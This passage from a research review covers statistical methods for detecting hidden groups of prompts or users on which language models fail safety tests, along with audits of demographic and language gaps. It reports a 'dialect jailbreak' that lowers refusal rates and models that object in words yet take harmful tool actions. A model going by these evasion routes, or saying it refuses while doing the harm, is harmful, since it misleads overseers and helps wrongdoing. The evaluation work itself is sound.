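If the units are prompts, the simplest remedy is to form the groups from one set of replies and test them on another. Suppose a developer collects 20 replies to framed requests from each of 10,000 units, flags every unit with at least three failures, then collects 20 new replies from each flagged unit. The table shows the expected results in three populations.

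| Population | Units flagged | Failure rate in the first 20 replies | Failure rate in 20 new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit fails 2.9% of the time | 192 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Failure rates vary smoothly around 2% | 479 | 21% | 14% |
| 5% of units fail 20% of the time, the rest 2% | 464 | 22% | 17% |

In all three cases, the flagged units look dangerous on the first set of replies. The new replies show that the first population has no dangerous units, but they barely distinguish smooth variation (the second row, where failure rates follow the beta distribution used earlier) from two groups. That distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants a list of risky prompts, but it matters for any claim that a separate group exists.

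Held-out units are harder to use, because a plain mixture can assign them to groups only by their outcomes, and groups sorted that way tend to differ on those outcomes even when there is no real slice. The evaluator can instead check whether the two-group model predicts held-out outcomes better than the best single regression does. If each held-out unit has several outcomes, the evaluator can use some to assign its group and the rest to compare the groups. If features predict membership, the evaluator can assign groups from the features alone and then compare failure rates.

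All variants of a template should go on the same side of the split, since otherwise the held-out data partly repeat the training data.

### Selective inference

When new data aren't available, selective inference corrects the significance test for the way the groups were formed. Wan and colleagues' method for panel data estimates each unit's slopes and sorts the units into groups with K-means clustering. Like Akgün and Okui's correction, it then compares the observed difference between two groups only with differences that could arise in datasets producing the same two groups.

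This is called conditioning on the selection. The basic version also fixes the direction of the difference between the groups' slopes, meaning the relative sizes of the differences across features. A second version instead averages over possible directions, which makes real differences easier to detect and still controls false positives. Both versions need approximately normal unit-level estimates, whereas Akgün and Okui's test needs exactly normal noise, according to Wan and colleagues.

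Rare failures make even the weaker requirement hard to meet. In the fiction example, about two-thirds of group A's units would have no failures in 20 replies, so a logistic regression fitted to any one of them would have no finite best estimate.

Selective inference also corrects only for chance. Suppose harm rises with length along the same curve for every user, but some users send mostly short requests and others mostly long ones. Straight lines fitted to the two groups would really have different slopes, so a valid test could correctly reject equal slopes even though every user responds to length in the same way.

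### The JANUS audit

A safer approach is to describe the suspected slice without using outcomes, for example as "requests longer than 200 words", and test that description. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed a procedure called JANUS that tests many such descriptions at once. It tests named yes-or-no properties, called descriptors, and doesn't search for hidden groups. An evaluator could use a mixture to suggest descriptors, but only if the mixture was fitted to examples not used in the test.

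The procedure has two stages:

1. On a discovery set, compute each descriptor's lift, which is the error rate among examples with the property minus the rate among the rest. Then create decoys by shuffling a descriptor's yes-or-no labels across the examples, and compute their lifts too. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%.
2. On a separate holdout set, recompute the lift of each descriptor that passed. Confirm the descriptor if both groups contain enough examples, the lift has the same sign as before, and its size is at least 10 percentage points.

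The estimated share of false findings is (L/K) × D/R, where L and K are the numbers of descriptors and decoys, and R and D are the numbers of each that reach the threshold. If six of 10 descriptors reach a threshold, that threshold is acceptable as long as no more than 12 of 200 decoys reach it.

Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on answers from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a controlled test, the model had to find a code by looking up entries in linked tables, and the researchers made some questions require more lookups. The other two tests used samples from the public benchmarks MuSiQue and LongBench v2, where the true error patterns are unknown. The table also gives results for a standard alternative, which computes an exact permutation p-value for each descriptor and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for testing many descriptors.

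| | Controlled test | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Wrong answers | 58 | 66 | 59 |
| Descriptors tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Confirmed by JANUS | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed by the standard alternative | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false confirmation, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false confirmation, standard alternative | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a true 10-point difference | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
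| True difference that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time | 36–37 points | 36–37 points | 46–47 points |

Five of the six confirmed descriptors involved long chains of lookups, so they point to a single weakness. The model was wrong on 65% of questions with a long chain and 7.5% of those with a short one. The sixth descriptor covered questions where the needed rows came near the ends of the tables, and the model had a lower error rate on these. The long-chain descriptor was confirmed in all 200 random splits of the data, but the least stable of the six was confirmed in only 132.

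The zeros for the public benchmarks are weak evidence that no slices exist, because the procedure would almost always have missed a 10-point difference. In the simulations behind the last two rows, half of the examples had each property and the baseline error rate was 40%. A rarer property would usually be harder to detect with the same number of examples.

The false-confirmation rates were measured by shuffling the errors so that no real pattern remained. The standard alternative confirmed the same descriptors as JANUS with fewer false confirmations, so there is little reason to prefer decoys. Stricter permutation tests confirmed two to four descriptors in the controlled test and none elsewhere. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 cut JANUS's false-confirmation rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

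A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows why it is worth setting aside a holdout set. It used a different split and 34 descriptors, 20 of which had lifts of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Only one passed a stricter decoy threshold, and its lift shrank from −36 points in the discovery set to −5 points in the holdout set.

Repantis and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the number of holdout examples needed:

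n ≥ z² / (δ − c)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/π + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − π)]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the slice, δ is the difference between them, c is the minimum difference required for confirmation, and π is the slice's share of the examples. For an 80% chance of passing the holdout stage, z is 0.84. If a tag marked group B exactly, the formula would give about 360 framed requests, 18 of them from B.

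The minimum difference has to suit the failure rates. In the earlier chemistry example, framed requests fail 9.2% of the time on chemistry and 2.2% on other subjects. This 7-point difference is below the 10-point minimum, so collecting more data would make confirmation less likely. With a minimum of 3 points, about 380 framed requests would be enough for the holdout stage.

### A latent class need not be a population

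Psychologists face a similar problem with test questions that work differently for people of the same ability. When they don't know which people are affected, they fit mixture models to the answers and call the resulting groups latent classes. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, warn that clear statistical separation doesn't establish what the classes mean. Classes can also appear because the model assumes the wrong distribution of ability, omits a second ability, or treats related answers as independent. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence from outside the fitted data.

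They recommend comparing three models, and the comparison also works for safety tests with repeated outcomes. The first is a single regression. The second lets units differ in their overall failure rate, without assuming that these rates follow a bell curve, but gives the features the same effect on every unit. The third lets the features' effects differ between groups. If the second model improves on the first, units differ in overall risk. Only an improvement from the second to the third is evidence that groups have different triggers.

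In Van Horn and colleagues' analysis of parenting and children's social skills, BIC selected three classes, but two of them had almost the same slope for parenting and differed mainly in the children's average social skills.

A latent class can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to a real group of people. In *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026), Wallin and Huang argue that ignoring differences between people can bias other estimates, even if nobody can say what the classes represent. Similarly, a mixture model might improve a forecast of the average failure rate without identifying a group of users that a developer could protect.

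Size is a poor test of whether a class is real, and for a rare slice, replication is a better one. Van Horn and colleagues suggest interpreting only classes that contain more than 10% of people, because smaller ones may just be collections of unusual observations. Under that rule, a developer would dismiss group B, which contains 5% of units.

### Tests for a claimed slice

No single test covers every source of false groups, so an evaluator should run as many of these tests on a claimed slice as the data allow.

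1. Have people read a sample of the replies that the judge marked as failures, without telling them which ones come from the slice. Most of those from the slice should be real failures.
2. Merge near-duplicate prompts, or treat each template as one unit, and refit. The slice should still be there.
3. Compare the mixture with a single regression that includes curves and interactions and, if there are repeated outcomes, lets failure rates vary smoothly between units. The mixture should predict held-out data better.
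4. Refit with different noise assumptions and many random starts. The sizes and coefficients of the groups should stay about the same. In one of Van Horn and colleagues' simulations with two real groups, about 59% of three-group fits never reached their best solution twice, so failure to repeat a solution is a warning of too many groups.
5. Compare the predicted and actual spread of outcomes at each feature value, as in the length example.
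6. Generate artificial outcomes from the best single regression, keep the real features, and repeat the whole search, including the choice of the number of groups. A slice as strong as the claimed one should rarely appear.
7. Collect new replies from the units in the slice. Their failure rate should stay well above that of the other units.
8. Describe the slice using features alone, fix the description, and test it on new prompts with a permutation test, correcting for the number of descriptions tried. If no description predicts membership, as in the original fiction example, this test isn't possible and the seventh matters more.
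9. Add the suspected trigger to some requests and remove it from others, leaving the rest of the wording unchanged. Failures should rise and fall with the trigger in the slice, and do so less or not at all elsewhere.
10. If the slice fails a test, calculate how large a difference that test could have detected. A slice that fails a test with little power may still be real.

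## How large are the known safety differences, and could the method find them?

Audits that record which group each user or prompt belongs to have found differences in failure rates from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 40 points. Their results also indicate how hard it would have been to find the same groups without the labels. Most gaps between demographic groups would be practically undetectable, while finding the two largest gaps below would take 4 and 15 outcomes per user.

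### Differences of a few percentage points

*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 5,747 requests for help with crimes, based on Chinese and US court judgments covering 269 types of offence. To test the effect of identity, the researchers inserted a phrase such as "As a woman" into each request. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, for the increase in unsafe replies.

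| Group with more unsafe replies | GPT-4o, Chinese cases | DeepSeek-R1, Chinese cases | GPT-4o, US cases | o3-mini, US cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly users, compared with young adults | 4.2 to 7.2 | 3.8 to 6.7 | not significant | not significant |
| Ethnic or racial minorities, compared with the majority | not significant | not significant | 2.7 to 6.5 | 2.0 to 5.4 |
| Non-religious users, compared with religious ones | 3.3 to 7.3 | 3.1 to 7.1 | 2.2 to 6.1 | 0.9 to 4.4 |

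The intervals are approximate because the tests treated repeated uses of one request as separate observations. Differences between men and women were not significant for any model. Users in less prestigious occupations got more unsafe replies, but the effect was small. For GPT-4o, a gap of 50 points on the prestige scale corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 percentage points in the rate of unsafe replies.

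The content of the request mattered more than the user's identity. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to non-violent Chinese cases 8 to 18 points more often than to violent ones. On US cases, o3-mini helped users invent excuses for a crime 14 to 21 points more often than it helped them commit one.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared prompts by the group they mention rather than by who sends them. It tested 21 open models, partly on ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 groups. The next table gives the share of hateful prompts that led to an unsafe reply for the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

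| Model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 8.99% (mental disability) | 2.58% (Asian people) |
| Jais 7B | 3.80% (women) | 1.37% (Muslims) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.59% (Jewish people) | 0.05% (mental disability) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20% (women) | 0.04% (Muslims) |

The paper's figures give little support to its conclusion that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. A disability group has the single highest rate for only one model, Airavata, and mental disability has the lowest rate for DeepSeek-R1 7B.

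The smallest differences also depend on the judge. Llama 3.1's overall rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other, a difference larger than the gap between any two groups in its row. Refusals of harmless prompts don't have this problem, as noted earlier. Llama 3.1 refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the set.

### Differences of twenty points or more

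Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found larger gaps, though mostly not in safety as usually understood. They gave two open models about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence reply under each of six user profiles. Three profiles stated an identity ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"). The other three stated no identity and gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 12B refused as follows, out of 2,201 replies per profile:

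| Profile | Refusals | Of which explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 28.9% | 7 replies |
| States that he is White | 20.7% | 15 replies |
| States that he is Singaporean | 18.8% | 6 replies |
| No identity, AAVE | 5.4% | 3 replies |
| No identity, standard English | 4.5% | 5 replies |
| No identity, Singlish | 0.8% | 2 replies |

Only Singlish had a refusal rate clearly below that of standard English, although Haq and Saldías call the low rates for both AAVE and Singlish a "dialect jailbreak". Gemma refused slightly more often in AAVE than in standard English, so its low AAVE rate came from leaving out the biography, not from the dialect.

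Almost 98% of the refusals were "soft": Gemma asked for the full prompt or more context instead of finishing the sentence. Haq and Saldías count these as refusals because the user doesn't get the service requested. That is a reasonable way to measure unequal treatment, but we can learn little from it about safety filters. Explicit refusals were rare under every profile, and the White profile had the most.

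The largest difference is between languages. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, gave 30 models workplace tools and asked them to do something clearly wrong, such as removing women from a list of job applicants. They ran each of 108 scenarios in six versions with different kinds of social pressure, in five languages and with two system prompts, for a total of 194,400 trials. When the system prompt told the model to refuse unethical requests, Llama 3.1 8B took the harmful action in 1.23% of English requests and 40.22% of Hindi ones.

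Llama 3.1 is an extreme case. With the same system prompt, 14 of the 30 models had a higher rate in Hindi than in English, 4 had a lower rate, and 12 had the same rate in both, mostly zero. An AI model translated the scenarios from Portuguese, and no bilingual reader systematically checked the translations, so errors in them may account for part of the gap.

Bonás and colleagues also show that the size of a slice can depend on what the evaluator counts as a failure. In 8.6% of cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words and took the harmful action anyway. A judge reading only the text could have marked those replies as safe.

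### Which differences involve triggers?

Most of these results are differences in average rates. Wang and colleagues compared identities across all requests together, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* reports one rate per group. Neither result shows whether a feature such as fictional framing affects one group more than another, which would be an interaction between the feature and the group.

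Haq and Saldías tested for interactions between a prompt's topic and the user's stated identity. Their main model gives every prompt its own baseline, so that a prompt's difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of the user's identity. When a user said he was White, the odds of refusal were about 11 times as high for a political prompt as for one about gender. When the prompt stated no identity, the odds were about the same for both topics.

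Gemma refused stated Black users more often than stated White users. This looks like a difference in overall refusal rate. There is no clear sign that particular topics were responsible, since none of the interactions between topic and Black identity was statistically significant.

The evidence for different triggers disappears when the regression ignores which prompt each reply came from. In an ordinary logistic regression, politics multiplies the odds by 5.5 with a stated identity and by 4.4 without one, and the difference is not significant. Adding interactions worsens BIC from 8,629 to 8,680 when all prompts share a baseline, but improves it from 5,831 to 5,792 when each prompt has its own. An evaluator who fitted a mixture to single replies, with topic as the only feature, would be very unlikely to detect that topic matters more for some users.

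In Lumen-bench, harmful actions were significantly more common in Hindi and Portuguese than in English with the ethical system prompt, and in Hindi and Spanish than in English with a neutral one. This suggests an interaction between language and system prompt, but Bonás and colleagues tested each prompt separately, and a significant result in only one test doesn't establish that the effects differ.

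*Lost in Delusion* (2026) has a design better suited to the question. It tests whether the effect of a user's growing distress on a chatbot's safety depends on whether a delusion frames the conversation, and it allows for differences between simulated users and between conversations. Like the other studies, it relies on recorded labels.

### The same groups without labels

The figures below are for an evaluator who has the outcomes from these audits but not the group labels. They are calculated from the published rates and were not reported in the audits. They assume two equally common groups, the same failure rate for everyone in a group, and requests drawn independently from the audit's test set. They also assume that no recorded feature reveals the group, although in practice an evaluator could see that a request is in Hindi.

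Wang and colleagues plot the rates for each racial group but don't give the numbers. The last row therefore uses a difference of 4.6 points, the midpoint of their interval for GPT-4o, centred on the model's overall unsafe rate of 43%.

| Groups | Failure rates | Correct labels, one outcome per user | Outcomes per user for 90% correct labels | Users needed to detect two groups, two outcomes each |
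|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% and 1.2% | 69% | 4 | 300 |
| Stated Black and AAVE, Gemma 3 | 28.9% and 5.4% | 62% | 15 | 1,700 |
| Stated Black and stated White, Gemma 3 | 28.9% and 20.7% | 54% | about 180 | 190,000 |
| Non-White and White, GPT-4o | 45.3% and 40.7% | 52% | about 760 | 3.4 million |

The third column is 50% plus half the gap between the rates, as explained earlier. The fourth uses the binomial formula, with a normal approximation in the last two rows. The last row is sensitive to the assumed gap, and the evaluator would need about 380 outcomes per user at one end of the confidence interval and 2,200 at the other.

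The last column uses the correlation between a user's two outcomes. If the groups' failure rates differ by δ and average p, the correlation is

φ = δ² / (4p(1 − p))

and its standard error is about 1/√n with n users. The table gives the number of users at which the correlation is four standard errors above zero. For GPT-4o, the correlation is only 0.002.

Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that the groups correspond to race or language. Some users mostly ask about politics and others about cooking, and this alone would make each user's outcomes correlated. Such ordinary variation would almost certainly be larger than an effect as small as GPT-4o's.

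Users are harder to sort when the groups are unequal in size. Suppose the group with the higher failure rate contains only 5% of users. After one failure, the probability that the user belongs to that group is 63% in the Hindi example, 22% for stated Black against AAVE, 7% for stated Black against stated White, and 6% for GPT-4o. The most accurate rule would flag users after a single outcome only in the Hindi example. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly flag 201 of the 500 group members and wrongly flag 117 others.

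With 20 varied requests from each user, the evaluator could also sort the second pair reasonably well. The most accurate rule flags users with at least five refusals, which correctly identifies about 365 of the 500 members and wrongly flags about 35 other users. For GPT-4o, a user who received 20 unsafe replies out of 20 would still be more likely to belong to the majority, and it would take 28 unsafe replies in a row to make the minority more likely.

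The requests have to use different prompts. Haq and Saldías estimate that 97% of the remaining variation in Gemma's tendency to refuse, on the log-odds scale, lies between prompts, so sending one prompt 20 times would usually give much the same result each time. If the results were always identical, the evaluator's labels would be only as accurate as with one outcome, which is 62% for the second pair.

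### Better-chosen requests need fewer outcomes

An evaluator who can choose the requests needs far fewer of them. In the Gemma data, about two-thirds of the prompts were not refused under any profile, so they contain no information about a user's identity. Another 706 were "mixed", meaning Gemma refused them under some profiles and answered them under others.

The published counts give a good estimate of the refusal rates on these mixed prompts. Gemma refused only 18 prompts in Singlish, so it can have refused at most 18 under all six profiles. At least 619 of the 637 refusals for the stated Black profile were therefore on mixed prompts, which is a refusal rate of about 87% to 90% on those prompts. By the same reasoning, the rate was 62% to 64% for the stated White profile and 14% to 17% for AAVE.

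| Groups | Correct labels, one outcome: all prompts | Correct labels, one outcome: mixed prompts | Outcomes for 90% correct: all prompts | Outcomes for 90% correct: mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated Black and AAVE | 62% | 87% | 15 | 3 |
| Stated Black and stated White | 54% | 63% | about 180 | about 16 |

These figures are somewhat too optimistic because the same replies were used to identify the mixed prompts and to calculate the rates. If Gemma's replies vary from run to run, some prompts were mixed only by chance, and the gaps would shrink on new replies. An evaluator could choose the prompts using invented profiles and then measure the rates on a second set of replies. This works only if the evaluator already suspects a difference, such as one based on stated identity, and so knows which profiles to invent.

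The 706 prompts could be a hidden slice, a group of prompts on which a stated identity triggers refusal, or they could come from a single smooth distribution. Suppose that stating an identity adds 4 to the log-odds of refusal for every prompt, close to the 4.2 that Haq and Saldías estimate for the White profile. A prompt with a baseline of −10 would go from a refusal rate of 0.005% to 0.25%, which nobody would notice. A prompt with a baseline of −2 would go from 12% to 88%. The second prompt would probably be mixed and the first would not, although the effect on the log-odds is the same. The comparison of three models described earlier could help decide between these explanations.

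### Has anyone applied the method to safety data?

As of December 2026, searches had found no published study that fits a mixture of regressions to a language model's safety outcomes. Developers may have done so privately, and the searches may have missed studies that use another name for the method.

The closest theoretical work, by Li and colleagues, is motivated by ratings of which of two replies is preferred, not by records of safe and unsafe behaviour. Its experiments use simulated data.

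The closest application is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. The paper applies it to 192 models and 5,255 test items from eight safety benchmarks and finds three separate abilities behind the results. On several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. The method estimates hidden, continuous abilities of models and doesn't sort prompts or users into groups with different triggers.

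*Dialect vs Demographics* and *Lost in Delusion* both fit related regressions, in which baseline risk varies between prompts or between simulated users. These regressions allow for hidden differences in overall risk, but they assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and they test for different triggers only between groups the researchers have already named.

Nobody has applied the method to safety data, so we don't know how often it would find real slices there or report false ones. The evidence comes from simulations and from fields such as marketing and medicine, where the outcomes and features are different.

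An audit with recorded labels would be a fair first test. Bonás and colleagues have released their models' raw responses, which cover 648 requests per language for each model and system prompt. A researcher could build artificial users by giving each one several replies in a single language, remove the language labels, fit the mixture, and count how many users it sorts correctly. All versions of a scenario should go to the same artificial user, or the near-duplicates would link users who have nothing else in common. By the calculations above, the method should succeed for Llama 3.1 in Hindi and English with about four independent replies per user, but fail for most of the other models, whose rates in the two languages are much closer.

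## Do other ways of searching for slices do better?

Other methods usually do better when a recorded tag, or the text of the prompt, shows which units belong to the slice. Property searches check combinations of tags for high failure rates. Regressions and decision trees with interactions estimate how the effect of one feature depends on another. Embedding methods cluster prompts with similar meanings and errors.

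The table shows where each method works, using three versions of the fiction example, in which framing raises the failure rate from 2% to 20% in group B only. In the first version, group B has a tag. In the second, B is concentrated in chemistry requests, as in the earlier gating example. The third is the original, where B's requests look like everyone else's.

| Method | A tag marks group B | B is concentrated in chemistry | Nothing marks group B |
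|---|---|---|---|
| Property search | Framed requests in B fail 20% of the time | Framed chemistry requests fail 9.2% of the time, if someone tags chemistry | Framed requests fail 2.9% of the time |
| Regression or tree with interactions | Framing matters only in B | Framing matters more for chemistry, if someone tags it | Framing has a mild effect |
| Clustering of embeddings and errors | Only what shows in the text | A chemistry cluster with more failures than the rest | Clusters unrelated to B |
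| Mixture of regressions | Unnecessary | The same 9.2%, with a gating model that uses the tag | With one reply per unit, nothing reliable; with 20 framed replies per unit, 397 of B's 500 members and 67 false alarms |

### Searching through recorded properties

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, introduced SliceFinder, which defines a slice as a combination of recorded values, such as "framed as fiction and about chemistry". It checks single properties first, then pairs, then triples. To be reported, a slice must have a significantly higher error than the rest of the data and a large enough effect size. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the effect size is

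φ = √2 · (f_S − f_R) / √(v_S + v_R)

where f_S and f_R are the failure rates inside and outside the slice, and v_S and v_R are the variances of the outcomes. Once SliceFinder has reported a slice, it skips all narrower versions of it.

That rule keeps the list short, but it can hide the trigger. Suppose a tag marks group B. The effect sizes are 0.06 for framed requests, 0.37 for group B and 0.60 for framed requests in group B. With a minimum effect size of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in their experiments, SliceFinder would report the framed requests in group B. With a minimum of 0.3, it would report group B as a whole and stop there, so the developer would not learn that framing was the problem.

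Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, make the same criticism of SliceFinder. Their own method ranks slices by a score:

score = α(f_S/f − 1) − (1 − α)(n/n_S − 1)

Here f is the overall failure rate, n is the number of units and n_S is the number in the slice. The first term rewards a high failure rate and the second penalises small slices. By default, a slice must contain at least 1% of the data and at least 32 units.

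SliceLine also works up from single properties to combinations. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes the process for image models, where the first round might test "male" and the second "male and heavily occluded". A narrower slice can't contain more units or more total error than a broader slice that contains it. So if a broad slice is too small, or none of its narrower versions could score high enough, SliceLine can skip those versions without missing any of the top slices.

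When failures are rare, SliceLine's results depend heavily on the weight α. At 0.5, the value listed with the published algorithm, framed requests in group B would score about −16, so SliceLine would not return them, because it returns only slices that score above zero. At 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, they would score 4.9, higher than group B as a whole (2.4) and framed requests as a whole (0.1).

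Raising α further lets in false slices. At 0.95, a slice of 100 units needs a failure rate above 15% to score above zero, which would almost never happen by chance in this example. At 0.99, five failures are enough, and about one in ten random slices of that size would have five. SliceFinder limits such errors with a running budget for false alarms, which grows when a test succeeds and shrinks when one fails. SliceLine instead relies on a minimum slice size, a short list of results and human inspection, so a developer should confirm its top slices on separate data, as JANUS does.

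The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties. SliceLine searched a dataset of 192 million rows for combinations of up to six properties in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. But on some smaller datasets with strongly correlated properties, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to limit the search to combinations of three or four.

For safety tests, a more serious limit is that somebody has to record the properties. SemSlicer, from Yang, Hong and colleagues' *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), reduces that work by having a language model tag each text according to any criterion the user writes. A developer could use it to tag requests about chemistry and then search as before. Framed chemistry requests would score 1.7 on SliceLine at α = 0.95, but their effect size of 0.31 would fall below SliceFinder's threshold of 0.4. The developer would still have to think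 of chemistry as a criterion.

### Regressions and trees with interactions

A property search compares failure rates, so a group's general weakness can look like a trigger. Suppose the model fails on 10% of Hindi requests, whether or not they are framed as fiction, and on 2% of the rest. "Hindi and framed" would then have a high failure rate even though framing makes no difference. A logistic regression with an interaction between language and framing separates general weakness from a trigger, because the interaction coefficient measures only how much framing's effect differs between Hindi and other requests.

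Trees can select interactions automatically, but an ordinary decision tree is poorly suited to finding slices. Chung and colleagues point out that a tree divides the data into parts that don't overlap, so it can find at most one of two overlapping weak slices. In their tests with planted slices, searching all combinations was more accurate than using a tree, and K-means clustering of similar examples did worst.

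An ordinary tree can also miss a combination when neither property matters alone. For example, framing might raise the failure rate from 2% to 20% in English and lower it from 20% to 2% in Hindi, with equal numbers of all four kinds of request. English, Hindi, plain and framed requests would each fail 11% of the time, so no first split would improve the tree's predictions. The model-based trees described earlier would split on language, because they test whether the regression coefficients change between languages.

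Repeated outcomes cause a different problem. Fokkema, Smits and colleagues warn that a tree may find spurious subgroups if it ignores that some observations belong together, such as replies to the same user. If users' failure rates vary smoothly around 2% with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, as in an earlier example, 20 replies to one user carry only as much information about a user-level tag as seven independent replies. A 5% significance test that treated all replies as independent would then find a difference for about 23% of irrelevant tags.

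Fokkema and colleagues correct for this by combining a model-based tree with random effects, which give each cluster of observations its own baseline. Spuck, Schmid and Berger (2025) developed another tree method for clustered data, motivated by cross-national studies in which each country has its own effect. Both methods still define subgroups by recorded features.

### Domino: clustering by meaning and error

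Images and free text often come without useful tags. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), developed mainly for images, was an influential attempt to find slices in such data. It has three steps.

1. Embed each input with a model trained on pairs of inputs and text, such as CLIP for photographs. Images and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.
2. Fit a mixture model with EM. Each slice j has a mixing weight π_j, a bell-curve distribution N_j over the embeddings z, and its own probabilities for the correct label y and the model's prediction ŷ. The fit maximises Σ_i log Σ_j π_j N_j(z_i) P_j(y_i)^γ P_j(ŷ_i)^γ. A larger γ gives more weight to the kind of error and less to similarity in meaning.
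3. Describe each slice. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that matches the result best from a list of thousands.

Domino is a mixture model, but not a mixture of regressions. It assumes that the embedding, label and prediction are independent within a slice, so each slice has a single error rate that doesn't vary with the features. Domino groups inputs that look similar and fail in similar ways, whereas a mixture of regressions groups units whose failures depend on the features in the same way, even if the units look different.

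Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known slices, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had unreliable labels, and some broke a correlation the model had learned, such as birds usually appearing against sky. Domino found 36% of the slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, Domino's top description of a slice was its name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

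The mixture model was most useful for slices that were rare or had unreliable labels. For these slices in photographs, an average of 64% of the ten inputs it ranked highest belonged to the true slice, about twice the figure for the next-best method. On slices that broke a correlation, it did worse than a much simpler method that sorted the inputs by their correct label and the model's prediction.

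In a safety test, the correct behaviour is the same for every harmful request, so only the embedding and the outcome could separate the slices. If group B is concentrated in chemistry, a method like Domino could find a chemistry cluster, where the failure rate is 5.6%, compared with 2.1% for other subjects. If nothing in the text marks group B, its embeddings are spread out like everyone else's. A large γ might then produce a cluster of failures, but about two-thirds of the failing framed requests come from group A.

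### Can people use the slices?

A cluster of failures helps a developer only if someone can work out what the failures have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 15 computer science students could do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and described the kind of photograph in each set on which the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

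The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The figures cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers could not find enough matching photographs for the others.

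Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were right only 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot sets. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms select errors. A set might contain 20 failures that all involve snow even though the model handles most snowy scenes well. For the same reason, a developer who finds a cluster of failed chemistry requests should also count the chemistry requests the model handled safely.

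The three students who described each set also disagreed about what they saw. For the Domino and PlaneSpot sets, all three gave the same description 25% of the time, and all three gave different descriptions 30% of the time.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that descriptions generated by a separate language model may have little to do with why the tested model failed. Their method clusters errors by the concepts involved, so it requires a model that first predicts named concepts, such as "dark skin", and bases its answer on them. Ordinary chatbots have no such layer, so the method doesn't carry over to them directly.

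### Recent work on language models

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested a method in which an algorithm chooses an example, a person says whether it belongs to the slice, and a classifier learns from the answer. They used existing labels on a set of toxic and non-toxic comments to simulate the person's answers, and the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B as features. Choosing the examples on which the classifier was least certain worked best.

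For comments tagged "disagree", a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available. A simpler linear classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels. A few hundred labels were enough for the linear classifier on slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, but it hardly improved on slices based on reactions, such as "sad", with fewer than 1,000.

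These figures measure how well the classifier recognised slices that people had already defined. Accuracy would also be a poor measure for a slice as rare as group B. The method depends on a person being able to recognise members of the slice, so it could help with chemistry requests but not with a group whose members can't be identified from the text.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for differences between two models. For every word in a large collection of texts, it combines an embedding of the word in its context with the probability each model gave that word. A neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 features from these combinations and represents each word with a few of them. The method keeps the features on which the two models clearly differ, and a language model describes the words that activate each one most strongly. Since a word can have several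 features, the resulting slices can overlap.

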